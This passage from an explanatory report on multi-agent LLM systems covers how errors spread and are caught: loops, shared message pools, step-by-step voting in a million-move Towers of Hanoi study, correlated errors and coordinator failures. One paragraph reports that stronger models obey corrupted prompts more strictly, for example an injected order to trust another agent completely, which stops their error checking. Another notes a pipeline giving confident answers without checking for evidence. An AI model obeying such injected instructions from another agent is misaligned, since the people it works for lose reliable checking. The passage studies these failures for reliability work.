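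The figure is also consistent with loops failing to neutralise many faults. The three systems may differ in their prompts and roles as well as their layout, so the loop may not fully explain the result. A loop can also recirculate an error, as in the matrix model of teams, and it helps only if the agents correct mistakes more reliably than they repeat them.

Another protection is a shared message pool, which every agent can read. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a research summary, reports that pools gave a 25% advantage against memory faults. For example, an agent that loses the message with the agreed payment date can find the date again in the pool. This works only if the pool still contains the correct information, and the full history in Bu and colleagues' pipeline no longer contained it.

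Jia and colleagues also found that stronger models coped better with errors of meaning but were more vulnerable to corrupted prompts, because they followed those prompts more strictly. For example, a model that obeys an order to trust another agent completely stops checking for mistakes, so its ability to find them no longer helps.

### Voting on every small step

The strongest evidence that errors need not build up comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving the 20 disks used in the paper takes at least 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

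In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned a single move and the resulting position. This is close to a strict pipeline, in which one wrong position would ruin every later step. The system therefore made several calls for each step and accepted an answer only when it led every other by three votes.

To see why this works, suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that votes are independent, and that there is only one possible wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that puts the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))<sup>k</sup> times as likely as the second. The same is true of every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

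p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>).

If a single vote is wrong 1% of the time, the odds with a lead of three are 99<sup>3</sup> to 1:

| Required lead | Errors per step | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. In the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini made errors in about one in a thousand responses of normal length. Requiring a three-vote lead would reduce this to about one in a billion and give a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. The system solved it without a wrong move. It needed at least three calls per step, or more than three million in all.

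Keeping the steps small is essential. If each agent had to produce 1,000 moves with a 1% error rate per move, only 0.004% of its answers would be entirely correct, and finding two that agreed would take a huge number of attempts. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps each agent handles.

The voters in the puzzle system did not communicate with each other, and neither did the agents in Kim and colleagues' independent teams. But the puzzle system compared several answers to each small step before starting the next, while the independent teams worked on whole tasks and merged the results without a vote. Agents can therefore correct one another without exchanging messages, provided the system compares their answers early enough.

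### When agents repeat the same mistake

Voting fails if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Suppose a position confuses the model so that 60% of votes go to the same wrong move. With a lead of three, the wrong move wins with probability 0.6<sup>3</sup>/(0.6<sup>3</sup> + 0.4<sup>3</sup>) = 77%, compared with 60% for a single call. A few such steps in a million could ruin the run, even if the average error rate were very low.

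The researchers looked for shared errors of this kind. When they ran 10,000 random steps twice, no step was wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce. Many of these wrong answers were unusually long or badly formatted because the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Discarding such answers reduced shared errors far more than it improved average accuracy. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

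The puzzle also suits voting better than many agent tasks do. Two answers match only if they give the same move and the same new position. This is easy to check, whereas two paragraphs of a report are rarely identical. Each position also contains all the information needed for the next step, and every agent received a correct strategy. If the strategy had been wrong, the agents would probably have agreed on wrong moves. Similarly, if the personnel database returns four unused days instead of seven, three agents that read it will all vote for four.

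Conversation between agents can create agreement without new evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two such cases among teams that had to settle on a probability. In one, the paper attributes the failure to peer critique, which led the team to drop a correct minority view. A majority vote would also have rejected that view. In the other, the later stages of a sequential pipeline gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. These are single cases, so they don't show how common the problem is.

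Agents in a team may also repair fewer of each other's mistakes than one might expect. *MASIF* (2026) classifies errors in multi-agent runs by how the system handled them. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. A coordinator stepped in for 9.8%, and another ordinary agent compensated for only 1.4%. These shares suggest that much of the damping in a team happens inside single agents, but they don't measure how good each agent is at repair, since the others mostly get a chance only when the first agent has left the error in place.

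A coordinator sees every worker's output, so it has more chances to correct errors, but its own errors also reach every worker, as the outdated notice did in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Central coordination is therefore most useful when the coordinator can check results against something other than the workers' reports.

Using different models might make shared mistakes less likely, but there is little evidence for this. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Most of the teams combined a stronger and a weaker model from the same company. Mixed teams that debated scored two percentage points higher on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower. The researchers attribute most of the gain to the stronger model in each team, and did not measure whether the different models made different mistakes.
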